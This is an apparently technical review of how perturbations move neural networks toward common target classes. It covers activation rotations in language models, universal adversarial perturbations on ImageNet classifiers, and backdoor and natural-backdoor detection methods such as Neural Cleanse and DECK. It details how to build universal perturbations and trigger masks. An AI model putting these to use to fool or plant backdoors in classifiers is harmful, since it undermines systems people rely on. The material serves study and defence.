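Plateaus limit what the formula s²JJᵀ can predict. The Jacobian at the clean activation describes the flat part, where noise has little effect, but it may not indicate how far away the edge is. It can be equally small along two directions even if one reaches an edge much sooner than the other. The straight-line test can't identify the class beyond the nearest edge, because the experimenter has chosen the destination.

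### Real differences and random directions

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) directly measured the slope at the starting point, meaning how fast the loss changes as the residual stream begins to move in a given direction. It used GPT-2, an early language model, and compared differences between two real activations with isotropic random directions and with random directions matched to the covariance of real activations. From layer 3 onward, the loss was clearly more sensitive to real differences than to either kind of random direction. Since this held even for the covariance-matched directions, the higher sensitivity isn't simply due to real activations varying more in some directions.

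A perturbation's length predicted its effect on the loss poorly, because the effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction. The slope was a better predictor, especially in later layers and for small perturbations.

In the image networks, by contrast, the difference between two pictures lay mostly outside the sensitive subspace. Much of what distinguishes two photographs, such as the background, is irrelevant to the label. By layer 3, GPT-2 may have transformed its input so that more of the differences affect the prediction.

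The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the loss rises by the same amount whether the missing 0.5 goes to a single rival or is split equally among 50. A single rival would become the prediction, but if the 0.5 is split among 50, the correct token remains the most likely. We can't distinguish these cases using the sensitivities that Olmo and colleagues measured.

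### Feature-specific error correction

Plateaus might exist because the network has to suppress interference between features in superposition, while passing on real features, to compute reliably. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, call this feature-specific error correction. If this is right, a push along one feature's direction should have more effect than an equally strong push along a mixture of two features' directions.

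They tested this mainly in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. To keep the length of an activation a fixed, they rotated it by an angle α toward a unit direction d perpendicular to a:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d.

They made this change at layer 2 and measured the median response at the second-to-last layer over 30 short texts. For each pair of directions, they set a response threshold and found the angle needed to reach it along each direction alone and along mixtures of the two.

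Let x and y be the two components of a mixed push, each divided by the push that is enough on its own. The researchers fitted an exponent p to the equation

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If the layers in between were linear and the two directions had unrelated effects, p would be 2, because squared lengths would add. An exponent above 2 means a mixture of the two has to be pushed farther. For an even mixture, x and y both equal r/√2, where r is the total push, so the equation gives r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The last column of the table uses this formula to convert each mean exponent to an extra distance.

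| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Averaged random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Main axes of variation | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The first three types are candidates for real features. A contrastive direction is the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible. The other three types are baselines. The strictest baseline averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations, so it differs from a contrastive direction only in lacking a shared concept.

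The preference for candidate features is consistent but small. For contrastive directions, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layer, threshold or measure of response, and when they tested five other models. It fell steadily to about 2 as they rotated the directions toward random ones. A linear response could also produce an exponent above 2 for a particular pair if the two effects partly cancelled. Reversing one direction would then produce an exponent below 2, so chance cancellation should leave the median near 2, but the median for contrastive pairs was 2.30.

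The true effect may be larger, because the candidates are only estimates of the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact feature directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Training might produce general robustness to small changes, or later layers might push unusual activations back toward the region where real ones lie. A high exponent also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary searches, the directions with the highest exponents didn't otherwise behave like features.

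The exponent describes how easily a direction disturbs the model, but not how the output changes. Some of the paper's sample texts do show the output moving toward a particular theme. After a 30° rotation toward poverty, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" with a sentence about a person too poor to buy food. This is a weaker effect than a preference for one token, because many tokens can express the same theme.

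### Directions that change the next token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared how soon a model's text changes when its activations are rotated within different groups of directions. The method first removes the part of each activation that lies along the predicted token's unembedding vector. It then takes the 12 directions in which the remaining activations vary most across prompts, the next 16, and a third group of 33 to 51 directions. In ten language models, Guda randomly rotated the activation within one group at every step of text generation, about 70% of the way through the layers, which preserved the activation's length.

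| Rotated directions | Average position of the first changed token | Changed at the very first token | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 most variable | 1.17 | 64.0% | 42.3% |
| Next 16 | 5.63 | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Next 33 to 51 | 6.52 | 23.1% | 6.5% |

Rotating 12 random directions had a weaker and later effect, and produced a different kind of response, such as writing advice in place of a story, only 1.5% of the time. The average positions leave out texts that never changed.

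Guda's groups are ordered by variance. Guda describes the order as closeness to the prediction, but all the groups are perpendicular to the predicted token's unembedding vector. The ordering complicates the comparison with random directions, because a random rotation typically moves an activation by about 1.4 times the length of the part it rotates. Twelve random directions out of thousands contain very little of the activation, while the twelve most variable ones probably contain much more. The control rotates the same number of directions but probably disturbs the activation less, which may explain some of the difference in results.

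The same issue affects Guda's claim that direction matters much more than magnitude. In a separate test at an early layer, scrambling the large remainder outside the first two groups changed the next-token probabilities 60 times as much as halving its length did. The changes were 2.85 and 0.047 nats of KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. But scrambling also moves the activation about 2.8 times as far as halving does. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so distance alone could account for a factor of about 8. Direction probably also matters, but by less than the factor of 60 suggests.

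Later layers can undo a disturbance that happens only once. When Guda rotated the most variable directions at an early layer, that part of the activation turned by about 102° on average. By the second-to-last layer, it was within 2° of its original direction in all seven standard dense models. Recovery was weaker in the three models that route each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, and on varied prompts one of them was still off by about 30°. This recovery could come from active error correction, or from later layers adding new components large enough to swamp the altered one.

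These experiments record when the text changes and what kind of text replaces it, but not which tokens become more likely. The 64% of texts that changed at the first token could be used to check whether the same rotation produces the same new token after many different prompts. If it does, that token is a common target. If the new token varies with the prompt, the directions are sensitive but don't favor any one class.

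## One perturbation that sends most inputs to the same class

Universal perturbations tend to move most pictures to a few dominant labels that the attacker did not choose. They are also a convenient test for common targets, because every picture receives the same perturbation.

### Building the pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a blank pattern v, a limit on its size and a set of sample pictures. They then go through the pictures one at a time:

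1. If adding v already changes the picture's label, they move on to the next picture.
2. If not, they use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that carries the picture plus v over the nearest decision boundary.
3. They add this step to v. If v is now over the limit, they replace it with the closest pattern within the limit.

The method adjusts the perturbation v for one picture at a time, each time moving toward the class nearest to that picture, until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the pictures. It therefore never sets a single target class for all of them.

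Patterns built from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, with no pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, changed most of the labels that six networks gave to 50,000 new pictures. The rates were 93.7% for VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 78.9% for GoogLeNet, 78.3% for VGG-16 and 77.8% for VGG-19. Even a pattern built from 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The pattern built for VGG-19 also changed more than half the labels on each of the other five networks.

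A graph for GoogLeNet had an arrow from class i to class j whenever most pictures of class i received the label j under the perturbation. The graph split into separate groups, and most of the arrows in each group pointed to a single class, called a "dominant label." Each dominant label therefore attracted its own group of source classes.

Processing the pictures in a different order gave a very different pattern. The cosine between any two of five such patterns was at most 0.1, yet all five worked. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't report whether the five patterns had the same dominant labels.

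### Why a fixed pattern tends to have one destination

In a linear classifier, adding v to a picture x changes the logit of class c to

w_c·x + b_c + w_c·v.

The last term is the same for every picture, so v adds an amount to each class's score that depends only on the class. The class that receives the largest amount gains on all the others, and if v is large enough, the classifier assigns every picture to that class.

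A smaller perturbation can send different pictures to different classes. Suppose v adds 6 to the logit of "lizard", 4 to the logit of "curtain" and nothing to the other classes. If a picture's original class leads "lizard" by 4 and "curtain" by 8, adding v changes the predicted class to "lizard". If those leads are 7 and 3, the prediction changes to "curtain", which now leads the original class by 1 while "lizard" is still 1 behind. If v were three times as large, both pictures would be classified as "lizard".

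In the linear case, the logits of the pattern v on its own are w_c·v + b_c. If the biases are similar, this predicts that the network gives v the same label as most of the perturbed pictures.

We should therefore expect one label to dominate if a network responds to a pattern in roughly the same way on every picture. It is less obvious why deep networks do this when the pattern is so faint, and which class's score rises the most.

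One perturbation can change the labels of many pictures partly because the boundaries near different pictures face similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many pictures and found that most of these perturbations lie in a subspace with few dimensions. A random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed 38% of CaffeNet's labels on new pictures, compared with 10% for a fully random vector of the same length and 85% for a universal perturbation. Like the shared directions in the previous section, this similarity doesn't show which classes the pictures end up in.

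### The class of the pattern itself

In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) searched for a universal perturbation, a single pattern δ to add to every picture. They chose δ to make the network's output for a picture x plus δ as similar as possible to its output for δ alone. VGG-19 labeled their pattern "common iguana" with a probability of about 100%, and it gave the same label to 92.93% of pictures with the pattern added. For VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, the corresponding shares were 84.11%, 84.40% and 77.51%.

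Averaged over 10,000 pictures, the activations of a perturbed picture in VGG-19 grew less like the original picture's and more like the pattern's with depth. By the last convolutional layers, they mostly reflected the pattern rather than the picture. This fits the earlier finding that late layers strongly amplify perturbations in a few directions.

The match between the pattern's label and the pictures' labels is expected here, because the method searches for it. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) provides a better test. Its search only makes the last-layer activations of each perturbed picture point as far away as possible from those of the clean picture, and never uses the pattern on its own. Even so, in all nine networks tested, the label of the pattern alone was also the most common label of the perturbed pictures. With 1,000 classes, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

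| Network | Labels changed | Pictures in the most common class | Pictures in the five most common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.77% | 35.18% | 60.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.53% | 82.15% | 84.49% |
| VGG-16 | 98.45% | 93.32% | 95.95% |
| VGG-19 | 97.77% | 93.45% | 94.78% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.23% | 51.24% | 91.64% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.59% | 86.42% | 93.16% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.54% | 78.10% | 83.29% |
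| DeiT-S | 83.47% | 63.79% | 74.12% |
| DeiT-B | 85.58% | 79.32% | 81.09% |

An even spread would put 0.1% of the pictures in each class. The amount of concentration varies, though. The pattern for AlexNet changed nearly every label, but almost 40% of the pictures ended up outside the five most common classes. (The DeiT networks are vision transformers, so the effect isn't limited to convolutional networks.)

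These patterns carry some recognizable features of their class. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed patterns toward each class of a ten-class version of ImageNet. When magnified, the patterns showed shapes such as birds, dog heads and car outlines. The researchers cut random patches from the patterns and tested each one separately. The patches that most often moved pictures to the target class also looked most like that class to a person.

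However, universal perturbations contain much less information about a class than targeted perturbations computed separately for each picture do. Park and colleagues gave training pictures random new labels, added a perturbation toward each new label, and trained a fresh network on the result, so only the perturbations connected the pictures to their labels. On clean, correctly labeled test pictures, the network was right 74.5% of the time if it had been trained with separately computed perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, because a network can memorize a repeated pattern without learning anything useful about real birds or dogs.

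### Do dominant labels have larger regions?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space, which would make them easy to reach from most images. Borji and Lin tested networks that gave nearly all noise images the same label, which seems to support this idea.

Different methods can lead to different classes on the same network, which suggests that one very large region is not the whole explanation. For VGG-19, Ye, Qin and colleagues ended up at "common iguana", while Ye, Cheng and Huang ended up at "brain coral". For VGG-16, Ye, Qin and colleagues' method led to "sock" with ImageNet pictures and "church" with another collection of photographs, while Ye, Cheng and Huang's led to "brain coral". The two methods agreed on ResNet-152. Ye, Qin and colleagues found "theater curtain" with both collections, and Ye, Cheng and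 Huang found class 854, which is "theater curtain" in the standard ImageNet numbering.

Ye, Cheng and Huang also aimed patterns at ten other classes in VGG-16. These sent between 73% and 84% of pictures to the chosen class, compared with 94% for brain coral. An older targeted method sent between 24% and 82% to the same ten classes and 91% to brain coral, so brain coral's advantage doesn't depend on one method. But ordinary classes can attract most pictures too, so a class doesn't need an exceptional region to become a target. An untargeted search can turn a modest advantage into near-total dominance because it can keep moving toward whichever class is easiest to reach.

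### Directions that belong to a class

For each class, a network may have patterns that raise that class's score on almost any picture. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for such patterns in the curvature of the decision boundaries. For a class c, they moved pictures of other classes to the boundary with c and measured how the score gap between c and the original class curves there. They then averaged this curvature over the pictures to find the directions in which the gap curves upward most consistently.

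Moving a distance s along d changes the gap in favor of c by about

gs + ½κs²,

where g is the slope at the starting point and κ is the curvature. The first term changes sign with s, but if κ is positive, the second term is positive either way. Once s is large enough, both adding and subtracting the pattern therefore push the picture toward c. In a CIFAR10 network, for example, a mild pattern of diamond-shaped stripes turned a deer into a frog. The frog score followed nearly the same curve for most pictures, shifted up or down according to the picture. This is close to the fixed bonus of the linear case, except that the bonus grows with the square of the distance. If κ is negative, the pattern pushes pictures away from the class.

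This curvature could also make random noise push inputs toward a particular class. In a linear network, noise along d is as likely to lower the gap as to raise it. With curvature, noise of standard deviation σ along d shifts the gap toward c by ½κσ² on average, because the average of s² is σ². Curvature in other directions could cancel this shift. Jetley and colleagues tested chosen directions, not random noise.

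They also found that networks use the same directions to classify clean pictures. Keeping only the part of each picture that lay along a relatively small number of the most curved directions was often enough to determine the network's decisions. Removing the directions an attacker uses should therefore reduce accuracy.

One test of this used AlexNet and perturbations computed separately for each picture. Shrinking the pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail, reduced the share of labels the perturbations changed from 100% to 41.65%. It also lowered accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. Making the perturbations ten times as long removed most of the protection, raising the share of changed labels to 88.30%.

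Jetley and colleagues chose each class before looking for its directions, and found suitable directions for every class. Their results explain why a single pattern can favor a class, but not why an untargeted search leads to brain coral rather than another class. Explaining that would require comparing the norm of the pattern each class needs.

### What collapsed features can explain

Ye, Cheng and Huang attribute universal perturbations to neural collapse. If the activations of each class shrink to nearly a single point, a pattern that fools one picture of a class should fool the rest. As evidence, they report that building the patterns from one picture per class instead of 50 lowered the share of labels changed by less than one percentage point in all six networks.

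This argument explains why pictures of the same class move together, but not why pictures of different classes move to the same place. The symmetric layout of a fully collapsed network also can't explain why they move toward brain coral in particular.

Ye, Cheng and Huang report that collapse becomes stronger after the attack, meaning that variation within classes shrinks further relative to variation between them. But they grouped the perturbed pictures by predicted label, and pictures with the same predicted label tend to have similar activations anyway, so the grouping may explain part of this result. The dominance ratios are better evidence that the activations gather in the same place.

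### Searching for the cheapest route to every class

These results suggest that we can look for common targets by finding, for each class, the smallest change that sends inputs from all the other classes to it, then checking whether one class needs an unusually small change. Researchers first developed this method to detect backdoors, which attackers plant during training so that any input carrying a trigger, such as a small colored patch, goes to a chosen class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition network that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a specific symbol is present.

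Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with a mask m and a pattern t:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt.

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and 1 replaces it with the pattern. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, write the quantity to minimize as

L(M(x′), j) + α‖m‖,

where M is the network, L is the cross-entropy loss for target class j, and ‖m‖ is the sum of the mask values. The loss term favors changes that reach class j, the mask term favors changes to few pixels, and α sets the balance between them. The search adjusts m and t together over many clean pictures, and the whole process runs once for every class.

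Mask size measures how much of the image is changed, so a 3 × 3 patch has a mask size of only 9, however bright its pixels are. The universal perturbations above change every pixel slightly. A class could therefore be easy to reach with a patch but hard to reach with a faint pattern over the whole image.

To find an outlier, Neural Cleanse compares each mask size with the median. Here is a made-up example with ten classes:

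| Class | Mask size | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 52 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Automobile | 48 | 3 | 0.34 |
| Bird | 61 | 10 | 1.12 |
| Cat | 45 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Deer | 57 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 50 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Frog | 12 | 39 | 4.38 |
| Horse | 66 | 15 | 1.69 |
| Ship | 43 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Truck | 54 | 3 | 0.34 |

The median size is 51, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying 6 by 1.4826 gives 8.9, which would match the standard deviation if the sizes followed a Gaussian distribution. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 8.9. The usual rule flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags only "frog". With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the score for "frog" would be about 2.6 instead of 4.4, because its small mask would inflate the standard deviation.

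The rule flags classes that stand out from the rest, so it can miss easy targets when there are several. If five classes had mask sizes of 10, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and the other five had sizes of 50, 52, 54, 57 and 61, the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.76. The rule would flag nothing, even though half the classes were easy to reach.

The search can also miss a target class that is easy to reach from only some source classes. For example, a tiny mask might make the classifier label cats as dogs, while trucks need a large one. A mask that works on every class must be large enough for the trucks, so "dog" looks safe. Searching each pair of classes separately would find the weakness, but it takes 90 searches instead of 10 for ten classes, and 999,000 instead of 1,000 for ImageNet.

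### Starting from a universal perturbation

A mask search can settle on a real feature of the target class, such as an airplane's wings, and miss the planted trigger. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, tried to avoid this by starting from a universal perturbation toward each class. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut from every class to its target, so searching for such a perturbation should reveal the backdoor. Their method uses only 300 to 500 clean pictures. It first builds a pattern with DeepFool steps toward the chosen class, then adjusts a mask and pattern to make the change small and hard to see. In one network with a backdoor to class 0, the change found for that class had a size of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other classes.

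The table shows how many backdoored networks each method detected. TABOR is another detector that searches for masks.

| Planted trigger | Backdoored networks | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 patch, CIFAR10 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 49 |
| 3 × 3 patch, CIFAR10 | 50 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
| Patches of three sizes, ten ImageNet classes | 45 | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| Latent backdoor, CIFAR10 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
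| Trigger that varies with the input, CIFAR10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 175 | 148 | 143 | 171 |

Universal Soldier detected 97.7% of the backdoored networks, compared with 84.6% for Neural Cleanse and 81.7% for TABOR. (The paper's conclusion gives 157 out of 160, which doesn't quite match its tables.) More than half of its lead over Neural Cleanse comes from the 15 networks whose trigger varies with the input. Without them, the rates are 97.5% and 92.5%. It flagged only the correct target class in 165 networks, and the correct class along with others in six more.

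Neither Universal Soldier nor Neural Cleanse raised a false alarm on 65 clean networks, while TABOR raised one. With no false alarms in 65 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.5%. The clean networks also covered only two designs, both trained on CIFAR10.

Universal Soldier was also faster, taking 267 seconds per ImageNet network compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse, though its time appears to exclude building the universal perturbation. Xu and colleagues argue that similar networks can share one perturbation, but a perturbation built on another network can't capture a backdoor that exists only in the network being tested. The later adjustment would have to find that backdoor.

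### Natural shortcuts that look planted

Ordinary training can also produce small perturbations that send most inputs to one class, which researchers call natural backdoors. If the frog mask in the made-up example had a size of 30 in a network that nobody had tampered with, its index would be 2.36, and the network would count as backdoored under the rule.

In *DECK*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a natural backdoor in a downloaded, normally trained ImageNet network. By changing mainly the color tones of fish pictures, they made the network label 96% of them as a kind of bird. The new tones resembled those in real pictures of that bird, which suggests that the network relied on color as evidence for the class. They measured the size of each change by comparing the features that a separate network computed for the original and altered pictures. Most of the changes were about as small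 as those made by planted color filters in two backdoored networks, and some were smaller.

In the TrojAI competitions, organized by the US research agency IARPA, participants had to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Tao and colleagues report that many participants had large numbers of false positives, for example in the second round, because clean networks had natural backdoors. These competitions give better evidence about false positives than the 65 similar CIFAR10 networks.

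A natural backdoor is a real finding for someone looking for preferred targets, because a small perturbation does send most inputs to one class, and an attacker can use it whether or not anyone planted it. Whether the backdoor is natural or planted matters when the question is whether someone tampered with the network, and you can't tell that from the size of the smallest perturbation.

Backdoor searches may raise more false alarms as they cover more kinds of change. A small mask can't represent a color filter or a slight warping of the whole picture. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts the picture into another form, applies the mask and pattern there, and converts the result back. The search learns the conversion along with the trigger. With so much freedom, it can find changes that send inputs to a class but are unrelated to any planted backdoor.

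To narrow the search, UNICORN looks for a group of hidden activations that respond strongly to the trigger. It takes these activations from a picture with the trigger, combines them with the remaining activations from a different, clean picture, and checks whether the network still returns the target class. If it does, the trigger controls the label regardless of the rest of the picture. Across eight kinds of backdoor, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers caused the network to return the target class 95.60% of the time on average.

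This shows the method can reconstruct many kinds of trigger, but its success rate on backdoored networks doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms on clean ones. A natural shortcut in a clean network might pass the same test. In ordinary VGG-19, the dominant pattern found by Ye, Qin and colleagues also took over the late activations almost regardless of the picture.

The detection results in the table are from 2023 and cover small sets of image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes experiments by the program's test team on how well detectors work on natural trojans, another name for natural backdoors. The team also examined whether detectors submitted to the competition were too specialized and how sensitive they were to different kinds of network.

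### Enlarging the distances between classes

Training can also make every class harder to reach. The simplest approach is to add universal perturbations to training images while keeping the correct labels. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F this way, a newly computed perturbation changed the predicted label for 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the figure was 80.0%, so repeating the process didn't help.

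Other methods work on pairs of classes. The class distance from s to t is the size of the smallest change found that makes the network classify most pictures of class s as t. Zhang and colleagues measure it by the size of the mask. MOTH searches for a trigger in each direction between two classes, adds each trigger to pictures of the class it starts from, and trains the network to keep the correct labels. It concentrates on the pairs whose distance it can increase most.

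DECK does something similar for changes that affect the whole picture, such as filters. One network turns the picture into features, an adjustable layer alters them, and another network turns them back into a picture. DECK trains the adjustable layer until the classifier labels altered pictures of one class as another. It then trains the classifier on these pictures with their correct labels.

Tao and colleagues tested DECK on five networks that classify CIFAR10 pictures or photographs of house numbers. The table shows averages over the five networks, using DECK's own measure of distance. In the table, adversarial training means training on pictures that were each attacked separately.

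| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Average class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.53% | 1.42% | 26.24 |
| Ordinary, then MOTH | 91.62% | 2.94% | 25.32 |
| Ordinary, then DECK | 91.09% | 1.90% | 44.64 |
| Adversarial | 81.88% | 47.00% | 38.12 |
| Adversarial, then DECK | 81.57% | 46.64% | 49.58 |

DECK increased the distance by 63.89%, averaged over pairs of classes, and lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points. Adversarial training increased distances less and lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. But after ordinary training and DECK, the networks still failed on nearly every picture attacked with PGD, so blocking changes that work on a whole class does little to stop a perturbation computed for one picture.

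The comparison favors DECK because it measures distance with the same kind of changes that DECK trains on, whereas MOTH trains on small patches. Tao and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a separate filter attack on two networks. DECK's gain was 148.35% on the house-number network, about the same as before, but on the CIFAR10 network it fell from 52.66% to 20.42%. The improvement seems real, but its size depends heavily on the kind of change.

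DECK can also remove planted backdoors. In 50 backdoored networks with six kinds of whole-picture trigger, it cut the average share of triggered pictures classified as the attacker's target class from 99.06% to 1.94%. DECK also eliminated all the false positives from the top TrojAI participant's detector.

Tao and colleagues hope that developers will harden networks this way before publishing them, so that a backdoor planted later would stand out by its exceptionally short distance. Larger distances alone wouldn't be enough for the Neural Cleanse rule to detect it, because doubling every mask size also doubles the median and the spread, which leaves every anomaly index unchanged. The natural distances would have to become more even, or grow while the backdoor's distance stayed short. Doubling every distance wouldn't change the preferred targets either, because each class's nearest rival would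 still be the nearest.

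## Predicting the targets from distances between classes

The searches in the previous section compute a separate perturbation for every class or pair of classes. Measuring the distances between classes in clean data and predicting that errors go to the nearest class would take less computation. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into a method that lists the k classes most likely to receive errors. The method needs clean images and a trained network, but no noise or attacks.

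### From distances to a map of reachable classes

Pan and colleagues group pictures by the label the network gives them, then try four measures of the distance between two groups:

- the distance between the groups' centers after t-SNE, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional data as a flat map with similar points close together
- the Euclidean distance between the groups' means in the original space
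- the same distance multiplied by a factor that depends on the angle between the means
- the hopping distance, which counts steps between neighboring pictures

To compute the hopping distance, the method links each picture to its nearest neighbors. Each hop moves from a picture to one of these neighbors. The distance from a picture to class j is the number of hops needed to reach a picture of class j. The distance from class i to class j is the average of this number over all pictures of class i.

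The printed formula for the angle measure takes the cosine of a cosine, so the factor is 0.54 whether two means point the same way or in opposite directions. The paper also defines its feature space as the network's input space. If Pan and colleagues measured distances there, the network affects those distances only through the labels, and the stretching in the hidden layers doesn't affect them.

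They assume that an attack can move a picture only a limited distance. They call this limit the forbidden distance and base it on the model's average hopping distance. The map has an arrow from class i to class j if the distance from i to j is within the limit.

According to a lemma in the paper, an attack can move a class only along these arrows. The proof assumes that no attack can pass the limit, so the lemma follows from the definition of the map and gives no evidence about real attacks. The experiments offer some evidence, since the average distance moved under attack stayed below the limit in all four networks. But an average can stay below the limit even if many individual pictures pass it. The formula also divides by the total number of pictures, so pictures that keep their label seem to count as zero and lower the average.

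### Ranking the targets

To rank the targets, the method gives each reachable class a probability proportional to 1/distance, then adds up each target's probabilities over all source classes. Here is a made-up example with four classes, where each entry is the average number of hops from the row's class to the column's class:

| From | To cat | To dog | To deer | To truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 2 | 4 | 8 |
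| Dog | 2 | – | 4 | 8 |
| Deer | 2 | 4 | – | 8 |
| Truck | 4 | 8 | 8 | – |

The average of the twelve distances is about 5.2. With this as the limit, the map drops every distance of 8. From "cat", the remaining weights are 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 for "deer", which become 0.67 and 0.33 when scaled to add up to 1. The other rows work the same way:

| From | To cat | To dog | To deer | To truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
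| Cat | – | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.67 | – | 0.33 | 0 |
| Deer | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | 0 |
| Truck | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

For k = 2, the method lists "cat" and "dog". If every class produced the same number of errors, these two should receive 3.33/4, or 83%, of all errors.

The 1/distance rule has no derivation, and it probably spreads the errors too evenly. It gives a class twice as far away half the weight, but Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 is about 700 times as likely to cross a boundary 2 units away as one 4 units away. The totals also count every source class equally, although some classes produce many more errors than others.

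### How well the ranking worked

Pan and colleagues tested the method on one network for MNIST, one for Fashion-MNIST (ten classes of clothing pictures) and two for CIFAR10. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method. The last column appears to be the share of errors in which the network chose one of the four listed classes.

| Data and network | Accuracy without attack | Score at k = 4 |
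|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98% | 55.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 89% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR10, simplified ImageNet network | 72% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-32 | 82% | 99.9% |

(The paper's conclusion gives 64.3% for Fashion-MNIST.)

If errors were evenly spread, four classes picked at random from the ten would receive exactly 40% of them. Each of the six classes not picked has four picked classes among its nine possible wrong labels, and each of the four picked classes has three. The MNIST score is therefore only 15 points better than chance. In Wei and colleagues' digit experiment, which used the same attack on a different network, the digits 5 and 8 alone received about 54% of the errors.

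The CIFAR10 scores are far above 40%, but one dominant class could produce them. If nearly all errors go to one class, any list that includes it scores close to 100%, and a random list of four classes includes it 40% of the time. Pan and colleagues noticed that both CIFAR10 networks classified some pictures correctly again as the attack grew stronger. One network labeled a frog "deer" at a strength of 0.1 and "frog" at 0.2. Pan and colleagues treat this as a surprising recovery, but the network may have been labeling most of the strongly disturbed pictures "frog". In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) found that untargeted attacks starting from noise usually ended at "frog" in their CIFAR10 network and at 8 in their MNIST networks.

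Pan and colleagues suggest that the method does worse on MNIST because the digits are well separated and each has its own set of likely targets. That makes sense, because a single list for the whole network can capture only common targets.

The paper also compares its scores with those of two training methods for detecting attacks. One of them, reverse cross-entropy, scored 98.8% on MNIST and 92.6% on CIFAR10. Those scores measure how well a detector recognizes attacked pictures, whereas the paper's own scores measure how well its ranking predicts which wrong classes the pictures end up in, so a higher score doesn't show that one method is better.

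Their reason for preferring the hopping distance is also weak. They chose the measure with the lowest entropy, which the paper defines as the sum of −P log P over misclassified pictures, where P is the probability the measure gave to the wrong label that the picture received. An even guess of 1/9 adds 0.24 to the sum, a good prediction of 0.5 adds 0.35, and a bad one of 0.01 adds only 0.05. A measure that predicts badly can therefore have the lowest total. If the sum used −log P instead, giving a higher probability to the label the picture received would always lower the total.

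Pan and colleagues used only one attack, which is a further limitation. They justify this by noting that attacks made for one network often fool others, but that doesn't mean different attacks lead to the same class. Results from Pócoš and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. They ran four attacks on one MNIST network, each keeping a different measure of the perturbation small, and found that the number of errors for each pair of source and target digits was similar across the attacks. However, none of the four was a one-step attack.

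### Are attacked pictures already close to their wrong class?

Pócoš and colleagues also tested more directly whether distance helps predict targets. At each hidden layer, they measured the average distance from a clean picture to training pictures from its own class, from the class an attack later found, and from the remaining classes. On average, clean pictures were already closer to the class the attack would find than to the other wrong classes. This supports the idea, but an average doesn't show how often the attack reached the nearest wrong class.

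They then looked at the nearest neighbors of attacked pictures, counting only training pictures from the original class and the new one. In the early layers, most neighbors usually came from the original class. For two attacks that keep the total change small, this was often still true near the last hidden layer. Under PGD, almost all late-layer neighbors came from the new class in two of the three networks.

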